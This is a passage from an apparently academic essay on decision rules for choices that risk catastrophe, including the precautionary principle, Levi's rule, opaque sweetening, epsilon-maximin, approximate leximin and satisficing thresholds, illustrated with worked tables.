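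"Incommensurable" here means only that no amount of benefit can make up for a fatal outcome, as in theories that use lexical utilities. The outcomes can still be ranked, since a fatal outcome is clearly worse than a nonfatal one. Boyer-Kassem's second objection is closer to the problem of E and D. Outcomes can affect health, the environment, the economy and people in different regions, and he doubts that a decision rule should assume that all of these are comparable.

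He also argues that Peterson's weaker principle misrepresents precaution because it depends only on the probability of each option's most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a repair team could try either of two methods to fix a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose the first method kills the team in eight different states, each with a probability of 5 percent, and the second kills it in one state with a probability of 10 percent. Peterson's principle favors the first method because 5 percent is less than 10 percent, even though that method's total chance of killing the team is 40 percent.

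In a 2017 reply, Peterson suggested extending his theorem to incomparable options by assuming that if one of two incomparable options is permissible, so is the other. He acknowledged that this was controversial. The assumption would permit plan C in the example above, because B is permissible and C is unranked against B, even though A is better than C on every completion. Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in his answer, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), and doubted that Peterson could extend the theorem in this way.

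Stewart extends it without adopting any rule for incomparable options. He assumes only that at least one option in any finite set is acceptable, which is compatible with a complete ranking, an incomplete ranking or no ranking at all. He also allows some events to be incomparable in likelihood.

| Result | What precaution requires | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson, first | Prefer the lower likelihood of a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if the likelihoods are equal | Covariance, dominance, a complete and transitive ranking |
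| Stewart, first | Reject the higher likelihood, and allow either option if the likelihoods are equal | Covariance, restated for choices |
| Peterson, second | Prefer a sufficiently lower likelihood, if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely | Archimedean condition, dominance, a complete and transitive ranking |
| Stewart, second | Reject a sufficiently higher likelihood, if each option has one fatal outcome, neither is more choiceworthy and neither is negligibly unlikely | At least one exception |

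(Dominance is the requirement not to prefer an option if another does at least as well in every state.)

Stewart's first theorem shows that unranked catastrophes don't help the stronger principle. The conflict needs only one pair in which the milder catastrophe is the sole acceptable choice, such as D+ and D, however many other pairs are unranked. But a defender of precaution can easily avoid the conflict by dropping the requirement that either option be allowed when the likelihoods are equal. Stewart mentions that they may want to appeal to other considerations in such cases, and how bad each catastrophe is would be an obvious one.

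The second theorem replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker claim. It requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including a single catastrophe, where one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to the catastrophe but is still acceptable. The two options could be incomparable. The theorem also avoids Steel's objection that nobody can say non-arbitrarily which change in likelihood would precisely offset another, because it doesn't require an exact offset.

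Stewart's version also avoids the nuclear plant problem, because it adds up the probabilities of all the states in which an option leads to the same catastrophe. It would compare 40 percent with 10 percent and rule out the first method.

Boyer-Kassem's appeal to incommensurability therefore doesn't remove the conflict. But the weaker the assumption becomes, the less surprising it is that the principle contradicts it. The principle forbids every choice of a certain kind, and the assumption is that at least one such choice is acceptable. A strict defender of precaution can deny that any such choice is acceptable, but must then hold that no benefit, however large, could justify a sufficiently greater chance of the same catastrophe. That position is coherent, though many people will find it too strict.

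### Levi's two-step rule

Stewart then considers a rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi that applies trade-offs first and precaution second. It is for people who cannot settle on one probability for each state but can exclude some probabilities. They first keep every option that maximizes expected utility on at least one admissible assignment of probabilities. They then find each remaining option's lowest expected utility across all admissible assignments, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

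An example in Troffaes (2007), *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows how the steps interact. We know only that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. The table lists four of his six options, since the other two don't affect the result.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
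| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Sure thing | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Levi's rule chooses the mixed bet. The sure thing has the highest figure in the last column, so the second step would choose it, but the first step has already eliminated it. The tails bet has a higher expected utility than the sure thing whenever the probability of heads is below 41.25 percent, and the mixed bet does whenever that probability is above 35 percent, so at least one of them is always better.

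The sure thing is another option that is unbeaten but never best. Troffaes shows that maximality permits it, because no single bet has a higher expected utility under every admissible probability.

In this case, the first step reduces security only slightly, from a worst payoff of 2.35 to one of 2, but the loss could be much larger. Suppose one plan guarantees −1, a second gives 100 on heads and −100 on tails, and a third gives −100 on heads and 100 on tails. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the gambles has an expected utility of zero or more, so Levi's first step removes the safe plan even if we know nothing about the coin. The second step is then a choice between two plans that risk −100.

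Stewart observes that requiring an option to be best on some admissible probability can be quite a weak test under deep uncertainty. It often is, but in this example it rules out the only safe plan. People who put precaution first may prefer to reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximizing expected utility. Stewart attributes this approach to Paul Bartha and his co-authors.

Levi's rule has a different difficulty with E and D. His first step can use a set of utilities as well as a set of probabilities, so it can allow for different exchange rates between survival and freedom. Stewart's explanation of the second step assumes a single utility scale. A natural extension would take the lowest value across all admissible exchange rates, but the result would depend on the unit of measurement.

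In units of freedom, E has a value between −50 and −70, and D has a value of −60. E's lowest value is below D's, so the cautious choice is to risk D. In units of survival, E has a value of −100, and D has a value between about −86 and −120. D's lowest value is now below E's, so the cautious choice is to risk E. The catastrophes are the same in both cases, so a government would need a reason to use one unit rather than the other.

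### Opaque sweetening

The rules discussed so far also differ in whether they depend on *which* state leads to which catastrophe. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes people who have no preference between two items, even after either one is slightly improved. In his puzzle, as Doody retells it in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. Someone then adds $20 to one of the boxes. You have no preference between the holidays, even with $20 added to one of them. The puzzle is whether you must take the box with the money.

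In a version with catastrophes, let E+ be an extinction with slightly less suffering than E, and assume that E+ and D are also unranked.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | E | D |
| Sweetened | D+ | E+ |

If we compare the plans state by state, neither leads to a better outcome. On heads, the sweetened plan leads to D+ and the plain plan to E, which are unranked. On tails, the sweetened plan leads to E+ and the plain plan to D, which are also unranked.

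The sweetened plan is better if we compare the two plans' sets of worst outcomes. The plain plan could end in D or E, and the sweetened plan could end in D+ or E+, which are slightly milder versions of the same catastrophes. One set of worst outcomes is better than another if each outcome in the first is better than at least one outcome in the second. Here, D+ is better than D, and E+ is better than E.

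This comparison gives the same result as applying maximin to every completion. If a completion ranks E below D, the plain plan's worst case is E, and both D+ and E+ are better than E. If it ranks D below E, both are better than D, and if D and E tie, both are better than either. So the sweetened plan has the better worst case on every completion, and leximin prefers it too. A rule that permits only plans that are best on some completion therefore forbids the plain plan, even though the sweetened plan is not better in either state.

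Doody shows that four principles lead to a contradiction in such cases. The argument uses a third plan, the *swapped* plan, which leads to D on heads and E on tails.

1. According to *Neutrality*, we should be indifferent between two options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The plain and swapped plans do, since the coin is fair.
2. According to *Strict Dominance*, we should prefer an option that is better in every state. The sweetened plan is better than the swapped plan on both heads and tails.
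3. According to *Sensitivity to Sweetening*, if we prefer one option to a second, and are indifferent between the second and a third, we should prefer the first to the third. So we should prefer the sweetened plan to the plain one.
4. According to the *Never Worse* principle, nothing requires us to prefer an option to another that is not worse in any state. So nothing requires us to prefer the sweetened plan to the plain one.

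Most of the debate is about the Never Worse principle and Neutrality. Defenders of Never Worse think that our attitudes should match how the options actually compare, so if we know that the actual outcomes are unranked, we need not prefer either option. Defenders of Neutrality think that states matter only through the outcomes they lead to and how likely those outcomes are. Bader sides with them in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), arguing that we should compare the chances of better outcomes even when some outcomes are not comparable.

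According to one form of the appeal to actual outcomes, the government should not prefer the sweetened plan before the toss, because it would not prefer it after learning how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we should not always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information. Suppose one plan leads to D+ on heads and D on tails, and another leads to D on heads and D+ on tails. The government knows that it would prefer one plan to the other if it had full information, but before the toss it should be indifferent between them.

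A defender could answer that a lack of preference is different. Francis and Gustafsson think this needs an explanation, and they consider one based on the goal of getting outcomes we prefer. On one version, a state counts for an option if the option does better there, and counts as neutral if the outcomes are unranked. They show that this leads to a cycle. In terms of catastrophes, with three equally likely states, the cycle looks like this:

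| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | D+ | E | D |
| G₂ | D | D+ | E |
| G₃ | E | D | D+ |

G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1, and their outcomes in the other two states are unranked. If we treat those two states as neutral, we should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, we should prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3, which completes a cycle. As with the cycle among A, B and C, the mistake is to treat unranked outcomes as if they were equal. Leximin ties the three plans on every completion, because each has the same three catastrophes across the three states.

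The cycle does not refute the Never Worse principle, because the principle only denies that we must prefer the sweetened plan. Francis and Gustafsson give another argument against this denial, based on the considerations that make outcomes better or worse. In their example, a coin decides whether you become a lawyer or a poet, and one of two gambles adds $1 to the salary in either career. Both gambles give you the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the sweetened one gives you more money. So the considerations that matter to you favour the sweetened gamble, even though you have no preference between the careers.

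The plain and sweetened plans have the same chance of ending in extinction and the same chance of ending in despotism. The only overall differences are the better rations and the reduced suffering, which both favour the sweetened plan. This seems a good reason to choose it. People who accept leximin have another reason. When all the outcomes are ranked, leximin ignores which state yields which outcome, so they would need to explain why states should matter when some outcomes are unranked.

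Comparing whole plans in this way has a drawback, however. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proposes that if we prefer one gamble to another, we must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The sweetened plan passes this test because D+ is better than D, but a worst-case rule that uses a range of exchange rates can fail it. Suppose that F, the mixed catastrophe, loses 29 units of freedom instead of 31. A government must choose between a plan that leads to F for certain and one that leads to E on heads and D on tails.

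If α is 0.5, F has a value of −54, and the other plan's worst case is D at −60. If α is 0.7, F has a value of −64, and the other plan's worst case is E at −70. F is also better than the other plan's worst case at every rate in between, so maximin always favours the plan that leads to F. But F is worse than E at the lowest rates and worse than D at the highest, so it is not determinately better than either.

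Lederman shows that his principle conflicts with several otherwise plausible axioms when preferences are incomplete, including the standard independence axiom of expected utility theory. Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle. In their counterexample, someone might prefer a job with $160,000 and 35 days of vacation to a gamble with equal chances of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The first job pays more and offers more vacation than the gamble does on average, even if it is not better than either of the gamble's possible results.

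The same reply would work for F if the government maximized expected value, because F loses 50 units of survival and 29 of freedom, while the gamble loses 50 and 30 on average. But a defender of maximin can't appeal to averages, because averages depend on probabilities. They can say only that the gamble contains an outcome worse than F at every admissible rate, although which outcome that is changes with the rate.

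## Treating nearly equal worst cases as tied

Some catastrophes are easy to rank but almost equally bad. In the building-and-pausing example, the worst cases are −100 for building quickly, −98 for building slowly and −96 for the pause. Leximin chooses the pause because its worst case is only 2 points better than the next best, although both building plans do much better in the other two states. Someone who finds this excessive might want to treat nearly equal worst cases as tied.

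*Epsilon-maximin* does this with a tolerance, written ε. If two worst cases differ by more than ε, the option with the better one wins. If they differ by ε or less, the rule treats them as tied, and the option with the better second-worst outcome wins. If x₍₁₎ and x₍₂₎ stand for the worst and second-worst outcomes of option x, then x beats y when

x₍₁₎ > y₍₁₎ + ε, or |x₍₁₎ − y₍₁₎| ≤ ε and x₍₂₎ > y₍₂₎.

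The rule also needs a final tie-break, such as exact leximin. Otherwise it could rank (−98, −30, 50) and (−96, −30, 50) equally, even though the second option is better in one state and worse in none.

### Reasons for a tolerance

Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, study how to choose committees that represent every group in a population. They apply leximin to groups instead of states, starting with the worst-off group, but the arithmetic is the same. In one example, a committee gives two groups utilities of 0 and 1, and another gives each group 0.01. Leximin ranks the second committee higher because the worst-off group gets 0.01 more, even though the other group gets 0.99 less.

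Three reasons have been given for relaxing leximin: estimates contain errors, exact solutions are hard to compute, and some differences are too small to matter. Each reason supports a different size of the tolerance ε.

**Measurement error.** If each estimate could be wrong by up to δ, the difference between two estimates could be wrong by up to 2δ. With errors of up to 1 point, the gap between the pause and building slowly could be anything from 0 to 4, which would support an ε of 2. But only errors that affect the options differently count. Suppose all three worst cases involve extinction, and we may have misjudged how bad extinction is by 30 points. If that error shifts all three values equally, the gaps between them stay the same, so the error is no reason for a tolerance.

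Possible error in the estimates also seems a poor reason to declare a tie. The pause still has the best estimated worst case, even if the estimates may be wrong. Since maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, allowing for errors of up to 1 point lowers the three worst cases to −101, −99 and −97, which leaves the pause ahead.

A government choosing among millions of combinations of regulations may be unable to find the one with the best worst case. It might settle for a combination whose worst case is provably within ε of the best. As Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) note in *Lexicographic Optimization*, smaller tolerances typically require longer running times, so ε should be as small as the available time allows. If the government is comparing only three plans in a table, it can find the best worst case exactly, so ε should be zero.

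A difference might be known exactly, yet be morally too small to decide the choice. Henzinger and colleagues imagine someone who regards differences of less than 0.05 as insignificant and so prefers the committee that gives the groups 0 and 1. Of the three reasons, only this one supports ignoring a known difference. It is also the hardest to set a numerical threshold for, because a loss that is a tiny share of humanity's future can still be enormous in absolute terms.

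Whether a loss seems insignificant also depends on what we get in return. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) describes a house buyer who cares most about price. Few such buyers would let a few dollars keep them out of a much more desirable neighbourhood, but the same few dollars might reasonably decide between two houses on the same street.

Epsilon-maximin ignores the size of the gain. With ε = 3, it ranks (−98, −30, 50) above (−96, −30.01, 50), giving up 2 points in the worst case to gain 0.01 in the second-worst. If 2 points are too small to matter, 0.01 surely is too. Requiring the second-worst outcomes to differ by more than ε as well would block this trade, but the rule could still give up 3 points for a gain of 3.01.

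### A tolerance needs a scale

Unlike leximin, a tolerance needs a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful. If we replace the values in the table with their ranks, the worst cases become 1, 2 and 3, and a tolerance of 3 ties all of them, although the same tolerance does not tie −100 with −96 on the original figures.

To use the tolerance ε, we need a scale on which we can justify saying that the step from −100 to −98 is as large as the step from −98 to −96. The scale does not need a natural zero or unit, because adding 500 to every value leaves the differences unchanged, and if we multiply every value by 10, we can multiply ε by 10 too. On the total view, welfare provides such a scale. Someone who values both survival and freedom but has no rate for trading one against the other has no such scale, so they cannot use a tolerance to compare extinction with despotism. They might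 still use one to compare two similar despotisms.

### How the tolerance creates a cycle

The second-worst outcomes in the example are −20 for building quickly, −30 for building slowly and −40 for the pause. They rank the options in the opposite order to the worst cases, so the result depends on which worst cases are treated as tied.

| Tolerance | Worst cases that tie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | None | Pause |
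| At least 2 but less than 4 | Building quickly with building slowly, and building slowly with the pause | Cycle |
| 4 or more | All three | Build quickly |

If ε = 3, building quickly beats building slowly, because their worst cases tie and −20 is better than −30. Building slowly beats the pause in the same way. But the pause beats building quickly, because their worst cases differ by 4. Whichever plan the government chooses, the rule ranks another above it.

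A smaller tolerance does not solve the problem if the government has more options. Suppose it can choose any speed s from 0 (the pause) to 1 (building quickly), with building slowly at s = 0.5. Suppose also that raising s from 0 to 1 steadily lowers the worst case from −96 to −100 and raises the second-worst outcome from −40 to −20. With a tolerance of 0.1, every plan except the fastest loses to one that is slightly faster, because their worst cases tie and the faster plan has a better second-worst outcome. The fastest plan loses to the pause, whose worst case is better by 4. The same happens for any tolerance above 0 and below 4.

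The problem comes from ties that are not transitive. Duncan Luce studied this in 1956 with the example of sugar in coffee. Someone may prefer one cube of sugar to five, yet be unable to taste the difference between neighbouring cups in a series of 401 that runs from one cube to five. Luce called the resulting kind of ranking a *semiorder*. In Manzini and Mariotti's statement of it, on suitable sets of options, x ranks above y exactly when

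f(x) > f(y) + σ,

where f gives the value of each option and σ is a fixed threshold.

If f is the value of the worst case and σ is ε, the first step of epsilon-maximin is a semiorder, so it does not produce a cycle by itself. With a tolerance of 3, it ranks the pause above building quickly and leaves the other two pairs tied. Using the second-worst outcomes to break those ties creates the cycle.

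### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky described rankings of this kind in 1969 and called them *lexicographic semiorders*. People compare options on the most important criterion and go on to the next only if the difference is within a threshold. Tversky wanted to explain why people's preferences might form cycles, and he tested the idea with five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
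|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

He showed the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, so the difference between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. From 18 students he selected eight who had shown signs of cyclic preferences in a preliminary session, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Several tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, but the better odds when comparing a with e. We would expect this pattern if they looked at the odds first and ignored small differences.

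Later researchers doubted that the experiment had shown cyclic preferences. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reported a new version of the experiment, in which most of their participants' choices were consistent with preferences that are transitive at any given moment but vary over time.

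These doubts are about how people choose, so they do not defend epsilon-maximin, whose cycles follow from its definition. Even if people often did have cyclic preferences, that would not defend the rule, since they might be making a mistake.

Lexicographic semiorders are also very flexible. Manzini and Mariotti prove that any pattern of choices between pairs, even a cyclic one, fits some lexicographic semiorder, as long as the options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. So we learn almost nothing about whether a government's choices are reasonable from the fact that they fit one. Epsilon-maximin is more restrictive because it fixes the criteria in advance: the worst outcome, then the second-worst.

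### Measuring from the best worst case

We can avoid the cycle by comparing every option with the same benchmark, the best worst case available. We keep every option whose worst case is within ε of that benchmark, and among these we choose the one with the best second-worst outcome. Manzini and Mariotti define choice by lexicographic semiorder this way, narrowing the set of surviving options in successive steps. Henzinger and colleagues use the same procedure to find solutions while ignoring insignificant differences.

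The best worst case is −96, so with ε = 3 the band goes down to −99. The pause and building slowly are within the band, and building slowly is chosen because its −30 is better than the pause's −40. Because the band is anchored to the best available worst case, the rule always selects something, and the worst case of its choice is never more than ε below the best. Repeated pairwise trades have no such limit, because each could lower the worst case by another 3 points.

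Henzinger and colleagues show why the benchmark matters. They consider a pairwise test on which an option fails if some alternative improves a position by more than ε without making an earlier position worse by more than ε. In their example, four options have these worst and second-worst values:

- (0, 0.5 + 6ε)
- (0.5ε, 0.5 + 4ε)
- (ε, 0.5 + 2ε)
- (1.5ε, 0.5)

Each of the last three options fails because the one before it is 2ε higher in second value and only 0.5ε lower in worst value. The first fails because the last is 1.5ε higher in worst value, so no option passes. The anchored band initially removes only the first option, then selects the second.

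But the anchored band violates contraction consistency. If we remove the pause, the best worst case is −98 and the band extends down to −101. Both building plans fall within the band, and the rule selects building quickly because −20 is better than −30. So the rule selects building slowly from all three plans but rejects it when only the two building plans remain.

A lobbyist who wants the government to build quickly could therefore succeed just by getting the pause ruled out in advance. Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody chooses it. Suppose an official proposes a longer pause with outcomes of (−94, −50, 5). The band now goes down only to −97, which excludes building slowly. The original pause then wins because its second-worst outcome is better than the longer pause's.

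A defender could reply that the option to pause is relevant because it shows how much of the worst case is avoidable. Building quickly is 4 points worse than necessary when a pause is possible but only 2 points worse when it is not. This reply is reasonable if the tolerance limits how much avoidable harm a government may accept. It is less convincing if the tolerance exists because a 2-point gap is morally insignificant, since the gap between the two building plans is the same with or without the option to pause.

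The anchored band also fails to prevent cycles if the government considers plans two at a time, because with only two options it gives the same result as epsilon-maximin. The government could switch from the pause to building slowly, then to building quickly, and then back to the pause. To avoid this, it would have to keep using −96 as the benchmark even when it was no longer considering the pause.

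Small differences can still be decisive at the edge of the band. If the worst case of building quickly improves from −99.01 to −99, that plan enters the band and wins. The tolerance has only moved this jump, which came at −96 under exact leximin. The jump disappears if the government can choose any speed between 0 and 1, because the rule then selects s = ε/4. But the rule then always uses the whole tolerance, even if this improves the second-worst outcome only slightly.

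Errors near the edge of the band can also lead to a much worse choice. In another example from Henzinger and colleagues, restated here with ε = 0.01, three options have worst and second-worst values of (0.1, 0.2), (0.1001, 0.8) and (0.11, 0.2). All three are within the band, so the option with a second-worst value of 0.8 wins. If we underestimate its worst value by 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the tolerance, it falls just outside the band, leaving only options with a second-worst value of 0.2.

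They do prove a limited guarantee. If estimates are off by at most δ, any option the procedure selects is one it could have selected from the true values with tolerances between ε − 2δ and ε + 2δ, which may differ from one option to another. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has no particular reason to set ε at 3 instead of 3.1, but it does not limit how much worse the second-worst outcome may be.

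### Fixed bands

Another way to avoid cycles is to divide the scale into bands in advance and treat two worst cases as tied if they fall in the same band. These ties are transitive, since two outcomes in the same band as a third must be in the same band as each other. If we rank options by the band of their worst case and then by their exact second-worst outcomes, the ranking is complete and transitive, so it satisfies contraction consistency.

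The difficulty is where to put the boundaries. Suppose each band is 5 points wide and includes its lower boundary but not its upper one.

| Bands | How the worst cases fall | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −100 up to −95 | All three together | Build quickly |
| −104 up to −99, and −99 up to −94 | Building quickly in the lower band, the others in the upper | Build slowly |
| −102 up to −97, and −97 up to −92 | Both building plans in the lower band, the pause in the upper | Pause |

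Any of the plans can win, even though each band is wider than the whole range of worst cases. If every position of the boundaries were equally likely, building slowly and the pause would each win 40 percent of the time, and building quickly would win 20 percent.

Fixed bands also abandon part of the original idea of treating nearly equal outcomes as tied. With a boundary at −97, outcomes of −97.01 and −96.99 do not tie, but −102 and −97.01 do. No rule can tie all outcomes that differ by at most ε, rank all those that differ by more, and keep ties transitive. In the example, a tolerance of 3 ties −100 with −98 and −98 with −96, so transitivity would require −100 to tie with −96, even though they differ by 4.

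A boundary is easier to defend if it marks an important difference, such as whether anyone survives. But then the width of the bands has no special importance. Two outcomes in the same band might differ greatly, so the reason for treating them as tied can't be that they are nearly equal.

### How computer scientists define approximate leximin

Computer scientists need a definition of approximate leximin because they often can't find the exact solution. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* that even maximizing the smallest utility is NP-hard for indivisible goods, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of goods grows.

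*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) explains why a solution shouldn't count as good enough just because each of its values, sorted from smallest to largest, is at least 90 percent of the corresponding value in the leximin solution. Suppose the leximin solution gives three people utilities of (1, 2, 3). This definition would accept (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even if (0.9, 1000, 1000) were also possible. Once we allow the smallest utility to be 0.9, (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) looks very poor, because the second-smallest utility could have been 1000 instead of 1.8.

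We could instead recalculate the target at each step. Among solutions whose smallest utility is at least 0.9, the best second-smallest utility is 1,000, so an acceptable solution must have a second-smallest utility of at least 900. This rules out (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), but it also rules out (1, 2, 3), the exact leximin solution. Hartman and colleagues reject this definition because the exact solution should always count as a good approximation of itself.

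*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem. The goal is to train a model, such as a classifier, so that its highest error rate for any demographic group is as low as possible, then its second-highest, and so on. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 50, 50 and 0 percent for three groups, and another has rates of 50.2, 0 and 50 percent. The exact solution uses only the first, because any use of the second raises the highest error rate.

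Now suppose a calculation puts the lowest achievable maximum at 50.1 percent, which is 0.1 of a percentage point too high. A model can then use each classifier half the time, with error rates of 50.1, 25 and 25 percent. The second-highest rate has fallen from 50 to 25 percent, but the lowest has risen from 0 to 25. A similar example can be built with a much smaller initial error, so it is unrealistic to require every error rate to be close to the exact solution's. Diana and colleagues instead accept a model if small errors at each step could have led to it.

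In 2023, Hartman and colleagues adopted a definition that allows for both additive and proportional errors. In the additive version, one option is *substantially better* than another if it is better by more than ε at some position in the sorted list and no worse at any earlier position. An option is acceptable if no other is substantially better. Henzinger and colleagues had already proposed the additive version and proved that the acceptable options are exactly those that a step-by-step calculation could reach if each step fell short by up to ε.

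The following comparison, from Hartman and colleagues' 2024 paper, shows how much the definition matters. It allows a proportional error of 10 percent.

| Sorted utilities | At least 90% of each exact value | 2023 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 100) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| (9, 9, 90) | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| (9, 50, 50) | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
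| (8, 1000, 1000) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The 2024 definition multiplies every option's utilities by 0.9 and accepts a solution if leximin ranks it at least as high as every reduced version. It is more permissive than either of the others, but the paper shows how to satisfy it for many problems, whereas the 2023 definition appears very hard to satisfy. *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies the 2024 definition to dividing electricity.

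### What carries over to catastrophes

The 2023 definition has an advantage over epsilon-maximin for moral choices, because an option with even a slightly worse worst case cannot count as substantially better for having a better second-worst outcome. With a tolerance of ε = 3, the definition rejects building quickly, because the pause's worst case is better by 4. It accepts both building slowly and the pause, since neither is substantially better than the other. With a tolerance of 4 or more it accepts all three options, and with a tolerance below 2 it accepts only the pause.

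Hartman and colleagues prove that "substantially better" has no cycles and is transitive, so choosing the options that nothing beats satisfies contraction consistency. But the definition permits building slowly without recommending it. Someone who wants a tolerance because they think small differences in the worst case are morally insignificant would want the 10-point advantage in the second-worst outcome to decide in favour of building slowly, as it does with the anchored band.

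The proportional tolerances do not carry over so easily, because the computer scientists assume that utilities are never negative, and the catastrophes in the example have negative values. Ninety percent of −96 is −86.4, which is better than −96, so even the pause would fail the test. We could avoid negative numbers by moving the zero, but the result would depend on where we put it. If zero is at −110, the worst cases become 10, 12 and 14, and only the pause reaches 90 percent of the best. If zero is at −1,000, they become 900, 902 and 904, and all three reach 90 percent of the best.

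Results about lotteries also need care. In fair division, a coin toss between two allocations can give each person an acceptable expected utility. A coin toss between building quickly and pausing has an expected value of −98 in state 1, the same as building slowly. But the outcome will be either −100 or −96, so if we treat the result of the toss as part of the state of the world, the worst case is −100.

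Abernethy and colleagues study a method that avoids tolerances by combining all the outcomes into one number. It chooses the option that minimizes the exponential loss

L(x) = e^(−c·x₁) + … + e^(−c·xₙ),

where c determines how heavily bad outcomes count. As c increases, the result approaches the leximin solution, except for certain infinite sets of options in which even a tiny tolerance could lead far from it. The table gives the losses for the three plans, with lower numbers being better.

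| c | Build quickly | Build slowly | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.35 | 4.62 | 5.01 |
| 0.03 | 21.97 | 21.60 | 21.88 |
| 0.1 | 22,034 | 18,054 | 14,820 |

The method ranks building quickly first when c is 0.01, building slowly first when c is 0.03, and the pause first when c is 0.1. For any fixed c, the ranking is complete and transitive, so it has no cycles and satisfies contraction consistency. A tiny change in the worst case can change the ranking only if the totals are already close.

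However, this is no longer a worst-case rule, because improvements in other states can outweigh a worse worst case. It gives every state the same weight, which is mathematically equivalent to treating the states as equally likely and being averse to risk. Anyone who adopted a worst-case rule because they could not assign probabilities would need to explain why they now accept equal ones.

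## Satisficing thresholds for worst cases

We can judge whether each of two worst cases is good enough by comparing it with a fixed level, instead of measuring the gap between them. In the 1950s the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called this kind of approach *satisficing*, combining "satisfy" and "suffice".

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, distinguish several senses of "satisficing", two of which matter here. In Simon's sense, people set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $400,000, which saves the effort of finding every possible buyer. The philosopher Michael Slote applied the idea to cases where all the options are known at once. On his account, the seller may accept a good enough offer even when a higher one is available and would take no more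 effort to accept.

A government comparing three plans is in Slote's position. If it sets the threshold at −99, building slowly and the pause both pass, with worst cases of −98 and −96, so the government may choose either. But it could also choose a wasteful version of building slowly with outcomes of (−98, −30, 40), which is worse than the original in state 3 and never better. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding such choices by treating reaching the threshold as necessary but not sufficient. Other considerations, such as dominance, can then decide between the options that pass.

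### An acceptable minimum

Gardiner adapted his conditions for using maximin from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought they would have reason to discount estimates of probability, would care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. His principles of justice guaranteed them a satisfactory minimum, whereas utilitarianism might permit serious losses of liberty.

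These conditions imply a threshold, with the protected minimum above it and the worst cases of the alternatives below it. Suppose the pause led to outcomes of (5, 6, 10), the building plans kept their worst cases of −98 and −100, and anything below 0 was unacceptable. Maximin and satisficing would then both select the pause, and a government that cared little about gains above 5 would have a good reason to choose it.

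In the running example, the government has good reason to care about gains above the pause's minimum of −96, because they include avoiding catastrophe altogether. The building plans still have unacceptable outcomes, but so does the pause. The lack of reliable probabilities is still a reason not to use expected value, but it isn't enough to support maximin, because minimax regret doesn't need probabilities either.

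### Counting failures

We could still use a threshold by counting how many of a plan's outcomes fall below it. The building-and-pausing table gives these results:

| Threshold | Build quickly | Build slowly | Pause | Fewest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Build slowly or pause |
| −97 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Pause |
| −50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tied |
| −35 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Either building plan |
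| −25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Build quickly |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All tied |

With a threshold of −97, only the pause has no outcome below the threshold. But −96 then counts as good enough, even though it is a catastrophe. With a threshold of −25, building quickly has the fewest outcomes below the threshold, because it leads to −20 in state 2, while the other plans lead to −30 and −40.

Counting failures, like leximin, can give results that depend on how finely we divide the states, but that is not a problem with a threshold of −25. Building quickly fails only in state 1, where the other plans fail too, so it would still have the fewest failures if we split any of the states.

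A threshold of −50 separates catastrophes from ordinary setbacks better than the others, but all three plans fail it once, so the verdict depends on how we break the tie. If we choose the smallest shortfall, the pause wins at 46 points below the threshold, compared with 48 for building slowly and 50 for building quickly. If we compare second-worst outcomes instead, building quickly wins with −20.

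The first of these tie-breaks is equivalent to maximin. When every plan has an outcome below the threshold, a plan's largest shortfall is the threshold minus its worst case, so this shortfall is smallest for the plan with the best worst case, wherever the threshold is set.

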